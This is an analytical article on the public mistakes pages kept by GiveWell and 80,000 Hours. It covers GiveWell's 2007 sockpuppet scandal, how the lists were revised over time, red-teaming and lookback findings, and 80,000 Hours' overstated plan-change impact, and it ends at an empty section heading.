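# Public mistakes pages at GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and whether alignment research groups could use them

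## What is a public mistakes page, and where did the practice come from?

A mistakes page is a public web page where an organization or person keeps a running list of their own errors. The charity evaluator GiveWell has kept one since about 2009, and several other groups in effective altruism now do the same. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. Its members tend to judge an organization by its counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Estimates of this impact are easy to get wrong and hard for outsiders to check, which may be part of why mistakes pages caught on there.

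GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 after working at a hedge fund, researches charities in global health and development and tells donors where their money will do the most good. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of working hours in a career, gives free career advice to students and professionals. The Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA, runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the effective altruism movement's main online forum.

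All three organizations have relied heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, has long been the main funder of 80,000 Hours and CEA. It started within GiveWell, as an editor's note on an old post by Karnofsky explains. GiveWell also has many individual donors, but its *Responses to Board comments* (2023) puts Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell and its recommendations at $350 million in 2022 and forecasts further declines. The mistakes pages are therefore read both by members of the public, who can see only what the organizations publish, and by a large funder that can presumably ask for more in private.

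The format might also suit alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but the fit isn't obvious. Much of the field consists of research agendas, lines of work that people pursue for years because they believe a particular approach will solve a particular problem. When an agenda goes badly, the outcome may be a negative result (a finding that a method didn't work as hoped), and it can be hard to say whether anyone made a mistake.

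Several other kinds of document overlap with a mistakes page. A correction notice appears on the item it corrects, so only people who open that item see it. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* opens with one. GiveWell published the post on July 9, found an error in an impact estimate on July 21, rechecked both of the underlying reviews and corrected the text. A retrospective is a single document, written after a project or period, that describes what was tried, what happened and what went wrong. GiveWell's "lookbacks", which it writes two to three years after making a grant, are retrospectives. In an earlier one, GiveWell (2012) reviewed its analysis of VillageReach, once its top-rated charity, and attributed its failure to ask some questions to a limited knowledge of international aid and a process less thorough than its later one.

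An annual review covers a year's successes along with its failures. In an outside audit, someone who does not work for the organization reviews its record. GiveWell solicits outside assessments of its research and files them separately from its internal reviews. Red teaming means assigning people to look for flaws in a piece of work or a plan, and it can supply entries for a mistakes page, as it has at GiveWell. However, the organization itself chooses and writes the entries on its mistakes page.

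### The December 2007 episode

The oldest scandal on GiveWell's list of mistakes is about honesty, and it happened while the group was asking charities to be more transparent. On December 20, 2007, a New York Times feature sent many visitors to GiveWell's website. A week later, GiveWell's blog post *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007) argued that GiveWell could always be wrong and so wanted as many people as possible in the conversation. Four days after that, Karnofsky publicly apologized for promoting GiveWell under false names.

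Members of MetaFilter, a community discussion site, had caught Karnofsky using two accounts to promote GiveWell. On the site's question board, he asked as "geremiah" for help deciding where to donate, then replied as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell. He returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and mark the reply as the best answer. According to the full account GiveWell later put on its website, he also sent ten emails to bloggers under a colleague's name, writing as if he had no connection to the organization. Hassenfeld promoted GiveWell on a Minneapolis site as "Talia", which was his girlfriend's name, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Maker Disciplines Second Founder for Deception* (2008). He did this on December 31, the same day Karnofsky apologized.

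In that apology, posted on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2007), Karnofsky asked readers to keep believing in him as "someone who will admit to his lapses and mistakes". The board met by conference call on January 3. Three days later, it announced that it was removing Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, keeping him on as a program officer and fining him (GiveWell, 2008). It also offered refunds to everyone who had donated since December 1 and promised a policy requiring staff and board members to disclose their affiliation whenever they communicated with others. Hassenfeld told the board about the "Talia" comment only after this statement was published, and on January 11 the board amended the statement to penalize him too.

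GiveWell was fairly open about all this, but it left some things out. The board posted the audio of its meeting but cut the session on staff performance on legal advice, according to GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008) (the Clear Fund was GiveWell's legal name). The first statement left out the size of Karnofsky's fine, and readers complained at once. A later GiveWell FAQ gives the figure as $5,000 for each founder, with one of the two sums going to Karnofsky's own professional training.

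Some readers thought the demotion was excessive. Others wanted Karnofsky gone, including commenters on *What would you do?* (2008), a post in which GiveWell board member Lucy Bernholz asked the public for advice. One commenter on GiveWell's blog predicted that nobody who did any research would ever trust the organization again. That turned out to be wrong, but GiveWell's survival doesn't show that the confession saved it, because its research also improved a great deal in the same years.

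The entry on GiveWell's mistakes page describes the episode more mildly than the full account does. In the entry, GiveWell describes comments on "many blogs" that lacked adequate disclosure and, "in a smaller number of cases", comments and emails that deliberately concealed who was writing. According to the full account, the founders left fourteen comments and sent one email without making their affiliation clear, and they wrote seven posts and sent ten emails that hid their identity or misrepresented their connection to GiveWell. The second group is smaller if only public comments are counted, but larger once emails are included (seventeen against fifteen). The entry also omits Karnofsky's criticism of other nonprofits, which Alliance magazine reported and for which one reader of the board's statement wanted an apology to the charities concerned. The entry does link to the page for the board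 meeting, where readers can find more.

### When the list began

The text of that entry is older than the list. *Year 1* is GiveWell's review of its first year, which it dates to June 19, 2008. The review grades the organization on four goals in a table with a column headed "Concerns and shortcomings". Publicity got the lowest grade, a C. The mistakes page repeats, almost word for word, the review's sentences about poor judgment, damaged reputation and the need for "the highest standards of transparency".

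The earliest outside description of a separate list seems to be *Giving is believing*, a post on the development economics blog Aid Thoughts. The post is undated, but it looks back on GiveWell's first two years and discusses a newly released report that ranked VillageReach first, so it probably dates from 2009. The list was then called "Our Shortcomings". In late 2010 Karnofsky told readers of the forum Less Wrong that the 2007 episode was on the "shortcomings list", one click from GiveWell's main navigation bar. By April 2011 people were also calling it the "Mistakes" section.

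So the list probably began between the middle of 2008 and the end of 2009. The current page gives an earlier date for one entry, labeling GiveWell's response to a June 2007 error in structuring grants "posted 2007". That date is probably wrong, because the entry describes grant decisions for which GiveWell didn't have enough information until the end of February 2008, according to its first-year review.

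The mistakes page most likely grew out of GiveWell's habit of grading itself once a year, and the MetaFilter scandal became its most embarrassing entry. GiveWell was arguing for openness before the scandal, and three of the four rows in its first table of shortcomings concern research, the website and administration. The scandal may also have prompted the page, since the timing fits and a group just caught hiding something had a strong motive to show that it hid nothing. However, GiveWell doesn't give that reason in any of these documents.

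Early readers also disagreed about GiveWell's motive. Aid Thoughts called the list laudable but said GiveWell seemed to be airing its mistakes "for the sake of extra publicity". In *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (2011), a discussion on the site that had exposed Karnofsky, one member found the page more self-critical than expected. Another assumed that GiveWell was hiding the scandal among trivial errors. A third disagreed, pointing out that GiveWell now listed its burdensome grant applications, a fault critics had complained about for years.

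### The reasons organizations give

GiveWell's main argument for listing its mistakes is consistency. It requires the organizations it funds to accept public discussion of their track record, good and bad, and writes on its list, "We expect the same of ourselves." Between July 2009 and November 2010, GiveWell rated charities with stars. In a blog post from that period, it told charities that the simplest way to earn a star was to publish a case study of a program that had failed. Doctors Without Borders had received its star for doing so. GiveWell ruled out "weaknesses that are really strengths" and reports that blamed everything on a lack of money. It pointed to its own shortcomings page as an attempt to meet the same standard.

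Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, puts more weight on the people its errors affected. It says its page is meant to acknowledge how its mistakes have affected others, share information about problems that people may have noticed, and help readers judge whether the fixes are adequate. It also advises readers to look directly at its work "rather than just taking our word for things". That is sound advice for reading any of these pages, since each organization is writing about its own mistakes.

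### How the practice spread

Giving What We Can doesn't say what its mistakes page was modelled on, though its invitation to suggest missing items closely resembles GiveWell's. The page also covers 2016 to 2020, when Giving What We Can was part of CEA. Two younger groups name their sources. The Sentience Institute, which studies social attitudes towards animals and AI systems, credits the pages of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, which does roughly for animal charities what GiveWell does for global health. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, cites GiveWell and 80,000 Hours in *Our Mistakes* (2022).

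The copies differ from GiveWell's original in their inclusion rule, the stated test for which errors go on a mistakes page. GiveWell says it tries to list mistakes that may have affected its decisions, that it could have prevented, and that taught it something it acted on. The requirement that a mistake be preventable excludes choices that were reasonable on the evidence at the time but turned out badly. The Sentience Institute deliberately includes errors that would have been hard to avoid even with more effort and insight, so its list runs from survey design down to the title of a TEDx talk.

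Giving Green has considered whether one of its disappointing recommendations was bad luck or a mistake. In 2020 it recommended the Sunrise Movement Education Fund, part of a youth climate campaign, and later concluded that donations in 2020 and 2021 had achieved less than it expected. The case for bad luck was that Sunrise's earlier work had probably helped make climate legislation possible, so the theory behind the recommendation was sound. But in January 2021 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that Sunrise might have been a great bet four years earlier and no longer was. Giving Green decided that "mistake" was a reasonable word because someone had made the right call with the information available at the time. This test is useful but harsh, since someone will have predicted the failure of almost any bet that fails.

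Aid organizations developed a similar practice at about the same time. Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity, published its first annual failure report for 2008, in which staff and volunteers briefly described projects that had gone wrong and what they had learned. Ashley Good, who worked on the reports, later founded Fail Forward, a consultancy that helps organizations do the same. Devex's *Are development organizations failing to learn from failure* quotes Good calling it "the ultimate failure" to repeat things that don't work, and notes that few charities will admit failure in public. A failure report is closer to a yearly set of retrospectives than to a mistakes page. The personal accounts make it better reading, but each report is a finished document, so nobody has to update the 2008 edition to say whether the promised change happened.

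### What an entry contains

GiveWell sorts its entries into "major" and "smaller" issues. Each begins with a date or a span of years and a blunt title, such as "December 2007: Overaggressive and inappropriate marketing". GiveWell then describes the error, and usually the harm, under "How we fell short", or "How we fall short" if the problem continues. It describes its response under "How we addressed our mistake", or "Steps we're taking to improve" if the work is unfinished. An older version of the page, which GiveWell keeps online, used "Steps we have taken to improve" in nearly every case. Giving Green uses questions instead: what did we do, why was it a mistake, and what have we done about it? The Sentience Institute mostly writes single paragraphs grouped by year, with no separate section for remedies.

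Most of GiveWell's remedies now show the date GiveWell posted them. Readers can compare that date with the one in the entry's title to estimate the disclosure lag, the time between an error, or its discovery, and its appearance on the page. The lag was five months for a scam that cost GiveWell $4,600 in April 2022. The 2007 marketing entry has no posting date, so readers can't work out its lag from the page.

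Some entries also have dated updates, which let readers check a promise against what followed. In December 2018, GiveWell wrote that it planned to make progress in 2020 on a backlog of unpublished research. In its next update, in September 2023, GiveWell acknowledged that it had posted nothing about its progress in 2020.

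## What does GiveWell's list record?

The newest version of GiveWell's list dates from November 2025. It has 43 entries, 11 under "major issues" and 32 under "smaller issues". Some are about millions of dollars and others are about dropped Skype calls. By kind of error, with each entry under the heading that fits it best, they divide as follows:

| Kind of error | Major | Smaller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
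| Communication | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Research | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Operations | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Staffing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Conduct | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 32 | 43 |

Communication here covers what GiveWell told, or failed to tell, donors, charities and the public, including research it finished but never published. Operations covers planning, money and the website. The three entries on conduct are the 2007 marketing, the use of donors' email addresses to find new donors through Facebook in 2020, and GiveWell's failure to disclose a friendship between its staff and the president of a recommended charity. A few entries could go in another category. One involves both planning and communication, because in late 2021 GiveWell badly overestimated how much it would raise and then gave donors the lasting impression that it had more money than it could spend.

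GiveWell lists ten of the eleven research errors under "smaller issues". The only major one is from 2007, when GiveWell had committed to one grant per cause. It therefore had to give the same amount to its best life-saving applicant and to an anti-poverty charity it had very little confidence in.

This ranking is odd for an organization whose main product is research. GiveWell doesn't explain how it decides which issues are major, but it says it has especially tried to include mistakes that might make donors reconsider giving to it. Many of the major issues are of that sort, such as the tone of its blog, its star ratings and its accidental publication of private material. These upset more people than a flaw in a cost-effectiveness model does, even when the flaw affects more money.

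The amount of detail doesn't match the importance of the mistake either. GiveWell spends a paragraph on its phone calls. It also reports that 98 people clicked through from an outdated version of its homepage to a charity that was no longer one of its top recommendations. But it gives no figures for the errors in its 2014 cost-effectiveness analysis of Development Media International and links to a blog post instead.

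### Four entries in detail

GiveWell's longest-running unresolved problem began in early 2016, when it started reviewing the evidence on many programs to decide which ones deserved more study. GiveWell writes that most of this work is still in internal documents because it chose to spend staff time on new opportunities instead of preparing old work for publication. It posted the mistake in 2018 and didn't update the entry for almost five years. GiveWell calls the unpublished work a "substantial failure to be transparent" but doubts that publishing it would have changed any recommendations. It adds that it can't be very sure of this, because preparing research for publication has sometimes changed its conclusions.

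GiveWell probably rewrote the remedy in this entry later and kept the old date. It labels its promise to make progress in 2020 as "posted December 2018", but the version online in March 2019 contains no such promise (GiveWell, 2019). In that version, GiveWell said it was planning a larger team, which it expected would let it publish its backlog.

GiveWell's latest update, from November 2025, is more precise, but it is mostly about grant pages, while the entry is about reviews of programs. GiveWell reports that it published 50 grant pages in eight months, more than in all of 2024, and that 22 pages were still missing over three months after it approved the grants. In the same eight months it published 11 reports on programs or research questions, and it doesn't say how much of the 2016 backlog is left.

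The entry on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is about an outdated assumption. GiveWell funds campaigns that hand out insecticide-treated nets, and a campaign's value depends on how many people would have got a net anyway. GiveWell assumed about 5%, based on trials about 30 years old. The country had since asked the Global Fund, a large international health funder, for more than 30 million nets to hand out at vaccination and pregnancy visits, according to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024). GiveWell initially guessed that these would reach 25 to 50% of children under three.

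To see how much this mattered, GiveWell assumed that half of a campaign's benefit comes from children under three and half from everyone else. It also assumed that 15% of everyone else would have another source of nets. The model already allowed for 5%, so the campaign's benefits came from the remaining 95%. At the upper estimate, the share of the benefit that disappears is:

0.5 × (50 − 5)/95 + 0.5 × (15 − 5)/95 ≈ 29%

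If other sources reach only 25% of the young children, the result is about 16%. GiveWell rounds this to a cut of 15 to 30% in estimated cost-effectiveness.

GiveWell made a similar estimate for vitamin A supplements, which may prevent some of the same deaths as azithromycin. GiveWell expects health programs to give this antibiotic to many more young children in places where child mortality is high. In Burkina Faso, infections other than malaria cause about 55% of deaths between the ages of one month and four years. One study found that azithromycin reduced deaths from all causes by about 14%, roughly a quarter of that 55%. GiveWell lowered the quarter by a fifth, in case the two treatments prevent partly different deaths, and concluded that it could be overestimating the benefit of vitamin A supplements by about 20%.

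Both figures are uncertain because the steps rely on data from one country, a single study or a guess, and GiveWell calls both calculations very rough. But readers can redo them with different assumptions, which isn't possible for most entries on the list.

The spreadsheet error of November 2018 is much simpler. GiveWell counted one funding gap twice when working out how much to recommend that Good Ventures, a foundation it advises, give to each top charity. As a result, it recommended $10.4 million instead of $10.3 million for Deworm the World, a program of the charity Evidence Action. Deworm the World pointed out the mistake, although it stood to gain the extra $100,000. GiveWell said it expected to deduct the same amount from a later grant, and seven years later the entry still describes the deduction as planned.

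In the same spreadsheet, GiveWell left out the overhead on $4.8 million that another charity, Malaria Consortium, could have used. The $480,000 error changed nothing, because there wasn't enough money to reach the limit. Both errors were on the list by March 2019, so GiveWell took at most about four months to disclose them.

### Red teaming

The net and vitamin A entries came from an exercise GiveWell ran from August to November 2023 on its four top charities, which have received over a billion dollars on its recommendation. GiveWell reports that about five researchers worked full time for two weeks on each charity. Most had little experience with the program, so they had less reason to defend the existing analysis. Five to seven colleagues who knew the work better answered questions and assessed the arguments, and one to four outside experts per charity sent written criticism.

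GiveWell identified 14 problems. It called four mistakes it should have caught already, and described the other ten as issues it had known about but put off. Three of the four became new entries on the list: ignoring other sources of nets and vaccines, ignoring overlaps between programs, and consulting outside experts too rarely. The fourth, taking raw data at face value, matches an entry whose remedy GiveWell dates to April 2024. All four were on the online list in December 2024, about a year after the exercise ended (GiveWell, 2024).

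The four mistakes are not clearly distinct from the ten other issues. New Incentives, one of GiveWell's top charities, pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums for having their infants vaccinated. GiveWell had put off studying what happens to vaccination rates when the payments stop. It now says this was a mistake, but it left it among the ten other issues and did not give it an entry.

GiveWell predicted that fixing these problems would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and stop it from making a similar amount. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, which GiveWell published in December 2025, puts the actual figures at about $37 million and $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Both are within the predicted range, but the range was wide and GiveWell assessed its own forecast.

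Most of the change came from comparing several sources on how many people die of a disease, instead of relying on one as GiveWell had before. This led to about $34 million in extra grants, mostly for malaria programs in Chad, and stopped about $14 million in other grants. So the research error with the largest known effect on grants is in a category that GiveWell lists as a smaller issue. The entry doesn't include the dollar figures because GiveWell published them a month after it last updated the list.

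The net error, by contrast, changed no grant decisions. GiveWell now estimates that 28% of children under five in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would use nets without the campaigns, and it gives similar figures for Nigeria, Chad and Zambia. This lowers its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25%, which is around the middle of the range it first guessed. For the vitamin A overlap, it now gives a figure of about 15%, but it gives 20% elsewhere in the same report.

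GiveWell seems to have gotten the direction of one admitted error wrong. In the entry on other sources, it writes that it may have underestimated how fast vaccination was rising in Nigeria before New Incentives arrived. It had assumed about 1.5 percentage points a year, while some surveys suggested 5. This would have made the program look about 10% better than it was. But when GiveWell analyzed survey data from 2013 to 2023, it concluded that the unvaccinated population was shrinking by 2% a year, not the 5% it had assumed. Its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness went up by 8 to 20%, depending on the state. GiveWell updated the entry's remedies in October 2025 but kept the original suspicion and didn't say whether the correction had raised or lowered its estimate.

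The red teams also missed a possible problem with GiveWell's vitamin A estimate. After the exercise, GiveWell received feedback arguing that the combined analysis of trials behind the estimate shows substantial publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished.

GiveWell doesn't have enough staff to red team everything it funds, so in 2025 it tried using AI models as critics (GiveWell, *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2026). Alex Cohen, a program director there, says in GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* that the models have become much better at spotting flaws worth checking.

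### Lookbacks

In a lookback, GiveWell gathers data on what a program cost and how many people it reached, reruns the cost-effectiveness estimate with what it knows now, and compares the result with the original estimate. When a reader asked how this differed from reviews going back to 2011, a staff member replied that GiveWell, then 18 years old, had reviewed the organizations it recommended but had never formally evaluated its past grants.

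In its first two lookbacks, published in July 2025, GiveWell estimated that its funding had averted more deaths than forecast in one case and fewer in the other. It now thinks its first $17 million for New Incentives averted about 7,900 deaths, compared with a forecast of 4,300, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell had expected the $5.5 million that Helen Keller Intl spent on vitamin A supplements in Nigeria to avert 2,200 deaths, and now expects about 450. It thinks that fewer children lacked vitamin A than it had assumed, and that more of them would have received supplements without the program. GiveWell infers all of these figures from costs, coverage and older research, not from a count of deaths.

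GiveWell now estimates that the Helen Keller program in those states does 2 to 11 times as much good as giving people cash, down from a forecast of 24 times. It still funds vitamin A supplements, and on its podcast page it rates its most recent grant to Helen Keller at 25 times the same benchmark. It attributes that rating to better analysis of where supplements do the most good.

That July, GiveWell corrected an error in its New Incentives lookback. It had announced that the full $120 million it directed to the program had averted, or would avert, about 27,000 deaths. But it had miscalculated the cost per death averted, and the corrected estimate was about 45,000 deaths. GiveWell also decided that its comparison had been misleading, because some of the money was still unspent and some of the infants hadn't enrolled yet. It rewrote the post to focus on the first $17 million and explained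 the changes there.

The mistake isn't on the mistakes page, though GiveWell updated the page four months later. GiveWell says it doesn't list every small research mistake, and this one didn't change its overall conclusion about the grant, but 18,000 deaths is a large error in a headline figure.

GiveWell has since done more lookbacks, and staff discussed several in the June 2026 webinar. The worst result was for Dispensers for Safe Water, an Evidence Action program that puts chlorine dispensers where people collect water. GiveWell had expected about half of people to use them, but the true share seems to be about a sixth. Evidence Action's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use. GiveWell became suspicious only because it was paying for a separate study in some of the same parts of Kenya. It now thinks most of the gap arose because data collectors departed from the written protocol,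 for instance in choosing which households to visit.

The nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did better. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after one. Child mortality fell by close to the 25% GiveWell had predicted, and a 2023 grant looks at least as cost-effective as it expected. Other errors may have cancelled out the error listed on the mistakes page.

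Adam Salisbury, who led five of the lookbacks, tries to separate what GiveWell could have predicted from what it couldn't. A grant for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania ran late because of Covid-19, which he considers hard to foresee. A grant for malaria vaccines in Kenya ran late because of a presidential election, which GiveWell should have anticipated. Only the second delay is the preventable kind that GiveWell's inclusion rule covers. The first is part of a failed bet, a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

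### What GiveWell removed and retitled

GiveWell keeps several older versions of its list online, so readers can check what has changed. In 2015, the list had 12 major and 32 smaller issues. By March 2019, it had 9 major and 25 smaller ones, because GiveWell had dropped 17 entries, six of them major, and added seven. GiveWell has not dropped any entries since then.

GiveWell also moved one entry from its major mistakes to its smaller ones. The entry concerns wrong information it gave in 2011 about card fees and Australian tax deductions on gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation. Only two donors asked for refunds, and both said they would give the money again once it was deductible, so the change seems fair.

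GiveWell doesn't explain the removals in the 2019 version. The closest thing to an explanation is the inclusion rule in the November 2025 introduction, where GiveWell says it hasn't listed missteps that mainly hurt its productivity or growth. The 2019 and 2024 introductions contain no such rule, although GiveWell quotes part of one in the entry on raw data. In 2015 the list's stated scope was much wider and included "strategies we should have planned and executed differently".

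The rule fits 12 of the 17 dropped entries. These 12 include about 75 hours spent managing volunteers who achieved little, a premature hire, a long report on a cause that GiveWell didn't find promising, and website failures that turned away several hundred visitors. Few donors would miss these entries. All 17 errors date from 2012 or earlier.

The other five are harder to explain this way. In 2011 GiveWell published overstated web traffic figures in three quarterly updates. In 2007 it told charities that it would award its grants by December, but it didn't pay two of the five grants until March. In its first year it also spoke too little with charities' staff, and its early reviews were so dense that few outsiders criticized their content. Both could have affected the quality of its research. The fifth is that its grant applications were burdensome, a mistake that a MetaFilter member had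 credited GiveWell for listing.

Some entries that GiveWell kept also fit the rule poorly. It still lists having finished fewer research reports than it planned in 2014. It also lists being slow to hire an economist as a major issue, although the main harm it describes is delayed research, and it adds that it may have recommended fewer charities as a result. GiveWell probably wrote the rule afterwards to describe a clean-up of old and mostly trivial entries, and it doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly.

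Some of the revisions make the list more candid. In October 2016 GiveWell went back over many entries and admitted that it hadn't applied some of its fixes consistently. For example, it had once misread a document from a charity called Village Enterprise and expected 41% of spending to go on business grants, when the actual share was 20%. It responded by having a second employee check key figures before publication, but it wrote in 2016 that this check didn't always happen in time.

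Other revisions make problems look more resolved than they are. In 2019, one entry marked "ongoing" covered unpublished reviews of both programs and charities. GiveWell later split it into two entries and dated the one about charities "2017 to 2019". The charity entry now describes GiveWell's response under "How we addressed our mistake", but GiveWell never published those reviews and, because they are out of date, doesn't plan to.

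The entry on staff diversity has changed in a similar way. It wasn't on the 2015 list. In 2019 its title was "Ongoing: Diversity", and GiveWell wrote that its staff was less diverse than it would like. By April 2024 GiveWell had retitled it as a failure to prioritize diversity in hiring from 2007 to 2014, "with ongoing work to improve". In November 2025 GiveWell removed that phrase.

The inclusion rule doesn't explain this change, since the entry is still on the list. The new dates are defensible, because the stated mistake is now GiveWell's neglect of the issue, and GiveWell says it has taken steps since 2014. But under the new title, GiveWell still calls diversity an area to improve, and its most recent description of its staff is from 2020. Anyone who reads only the table of contents will think the problem ended in 2014.

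## What does the 80,000 Hours list record?

80,000 Hours built its mistakes page from the reviews it publishes of its own work, whereas GiveWell keeps revising a single list. The page has ten parts, one for each review from 2012 to 2021–2022, with the newest first. It contains 52 entries, counting each bullet point in a group of smaller mistakes from 2018 separately. 80,000 Hours calls the entries a selection and doesn't say on the page how it chose them, but in an appendix to its 2018 review it defined mistakes as things that went badly and that it could reasonably have prevented. It listed other difficulties separately as "issues".

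The page has a group of smaller mistakes but is not otherwise sorted by severity, so anyone looking for the worst mistakes has to read all of it. The newest part opens with 80,000 Hours' promotion of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. This is followed by two sentences about advice that may have contributed to dangerous technology, and then an entry twice as long about abandoned office searches. Further down, 80,000 Hours reports that 1,700 people got free books without signing up for its newsletter, and adds that this may not have been a bad outcome.

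New entries also reach the public late, because 80,000 Hours adds them when it publishes a review, and the reviews come out late. It prepared its 2019 review in November of that year, held it back until its largest donors had replied about funding, and published it in April 2020.

### The overstated impact

In that review, 80,000 Hours found that it had been claiming too much credit for other people's careers. This is the most important entry on the page, and the closest equivalent on the three organizations' lists to a research group rechecking its main result.

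80,000 Hours measured its success by counting "plan changes". It counted a plan change when someone said they had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then scored the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do. 80,000 Hours intended a score of 1 to be worth about as much as one more typical member of Giving What We Can. Staff gave a score of 100 to people who took promising jobs in the organisation's priority fields, such as AI strategy research, and intended it to equal a donation of very roughly $1 million to $10 million.

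By the end of 2018 the scores totaled about 6,000 points. About half came from 21 people, 20 who scored 100 and one who scored 1,000. Under a second set of weights that 80,000 Hours considered more accurate, the same 21 people accounted for about 70% of the total. So the result depended heavily on a few judgments about what these people would otherwise have done.

80,000 Hours knew that these judgments were difficult. Its review for 2018 warned of a reasonable chance that the plan changes were worth much less than the organisation thought. The appendix also describes a flaw in the method. If one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change careers, another spends one hour, and Sally needed both, each group can claim the whole change because it wouldn't have happened without that group's help. But 80,000 Hours listed the difficulty of measuring its best results under "issues", and it called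 its growing confidence in those results probably its most important strategic progress of the year. One reader of an earlier 80,000 Hours review was still puzzled, after some thought, by the top scores and their dollar values.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then did a small outside audit. Cotra contacted some of the people who had made the top plan changes and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that its impact on the plan changes it tracked was half as large as stated in the 2018 evaluation.

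When 80,000 Hours rechecked its earlier claims, five of the 21 plan changes it had scored at 100 or more failed its new standard. It concluded that it had been too quick to believe it had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have got help elsewhere. It was unsure how far to lower its estimates, but thought its new standard was close to Cotra's.

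The entry lists other faults. When 80,000 Hours estimated the value of getting someone into a job sooner, it hadn't properly allowed for the skills and connections they would have built up in the meantime. Its case studies often sounded more optimistic than it intended. It had put a lot of work into a scoring system that many donors didn't find useful. Another error understated its results. In 2018 its standard for a score of 10 gradually rose, which it thought had lowered that year's count by about 20%.

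80,000 Hours doesn't explain how a factor of two would affect the case for funding it. In the 2018 review, it guessed that a typical plan change scored at 100 added a year or more of work on a top problem, by someone about as effective as its own staff. Each 100 points had taken 0.45 years of staff time. It concluded that the benefits were more than double the staff time spent, since 1/0.45 is about 2.2. If the benefits were half as large, the ratio would be about 1.1, so they would barely exceed the staff time.

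The dollar comparison holds up better. Donors and researchers had valued these career changes at $1 million to $3 million each, and 80,000 Hours put its cost per 100 points at $45,000 (the totals in the same review suggest about $53,000). Even half the benefit would be roughly ten times the cost or more. But 80,000 Hours warned that the dollar values could be too high. Both comparisons also leave out career changes 80,000 Hours never heard about and anyone it put off.

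80,000 Hours spent about one staff member's working year on two measures to replace the old scores. One applies fixed criteria to a wide range of career changes, so that staff can rate them faster and more consistently. The other is a deeper study of the few changes that matter most, with more questions about other influences and what would have happened otherwise. In its next review, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 changes on the first measure and a net gain of 11 on the second. It also cut its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018–2019 by 20% and raised the one for 2016–2017.

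The mistakes page includes none of these results. The entry still describes the first measure as unfinished and doesn't mention later doubts about the second. In a 2023 discussion, Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours, wrote that the case studies took hundreds of hours and that different raters often disagreed. Most of the studies relied on 80,000 Hours asking people, through its own staff, how much it had helped them, which encourages polite answers. Staff had last analyzed the case studies in 2020 and couldn't publish them. The new system's questions are better, but outsiders can't check the answers, which matters because an outsider found the original problem.

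### Bankman-Fried, biology and AI

Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. It had featured him in a story on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. It added an entry about this when it updated its mistakes page in March 2023 (80,000 Hours, 2023). In the entry, 80,000 Hours calls featuring him so prominently a mistake it deeply regrets. It removed most references to him but kept the story and the podcast page online, with notes about what happened.

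The apology is clear, but the entry contains little that another organization could learn from. 80,000 Hours writes that it has changed how it vets such stories, without describing the old checks or the new ones. It doesn't discuss what its staff knew about Bankman-Fried or could have found out, so readers can't tell how much of this was an avoidable mistake and how much was a failed bet on someone who deceived many others. The entry is also mostly about publicity and leaves open wider questions about the organization's advice. The new edition of its career guide, published later in 2023, puts more weight on avoiding harm and uses Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

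The biology entry may describe the most serious harm on the page. In a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The advisee published research to advance their career and later regretted it because they thought it might lay some of the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours doesn't say what the research was, how it learned of the problem or whether it changed its advice.

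Keeping some of this private is reasonable, since details could identify the person or draw attention to the research. 80,000 Hours had started recording "negative plan changes" in 2018 and withheld the details of the first five for fear of identifying people. But it could have described a remedy, such as a rule about when advisers must consult a specialist, without revealing anything about the case.

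The AI entry records a false impression many readers had from about 2017 to 2019, that 80,000 Hours cared about AI and almost nothing else. In early 2020 Mayer asked several people who were heavily involved in effective altruism what they thought its views were, then asked the staff for their actual views. Those polled thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers 2 to 5 times more highly than it did, relative to other work meant to improve the long-term future. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labor to go to AI as it actually did. The poll was small and informal, so the numbers are rough, but the gap was large.

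80,000 Hours responded by publishing broader lists of careers and problems, and a podcast episode that questioned the movement's focus on AI. It decided against a blog post saying that most effective altruists shouldn't work on AI, because an earlier post of that kind, about earning to give, had made a much stronger impression than intended. It may still have overcorrected. In a note added to the entry, 80,000 Hours writes that, as of July 2022, its recent content was more likely to have understated how important it thought AI was.

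### Errors that recur

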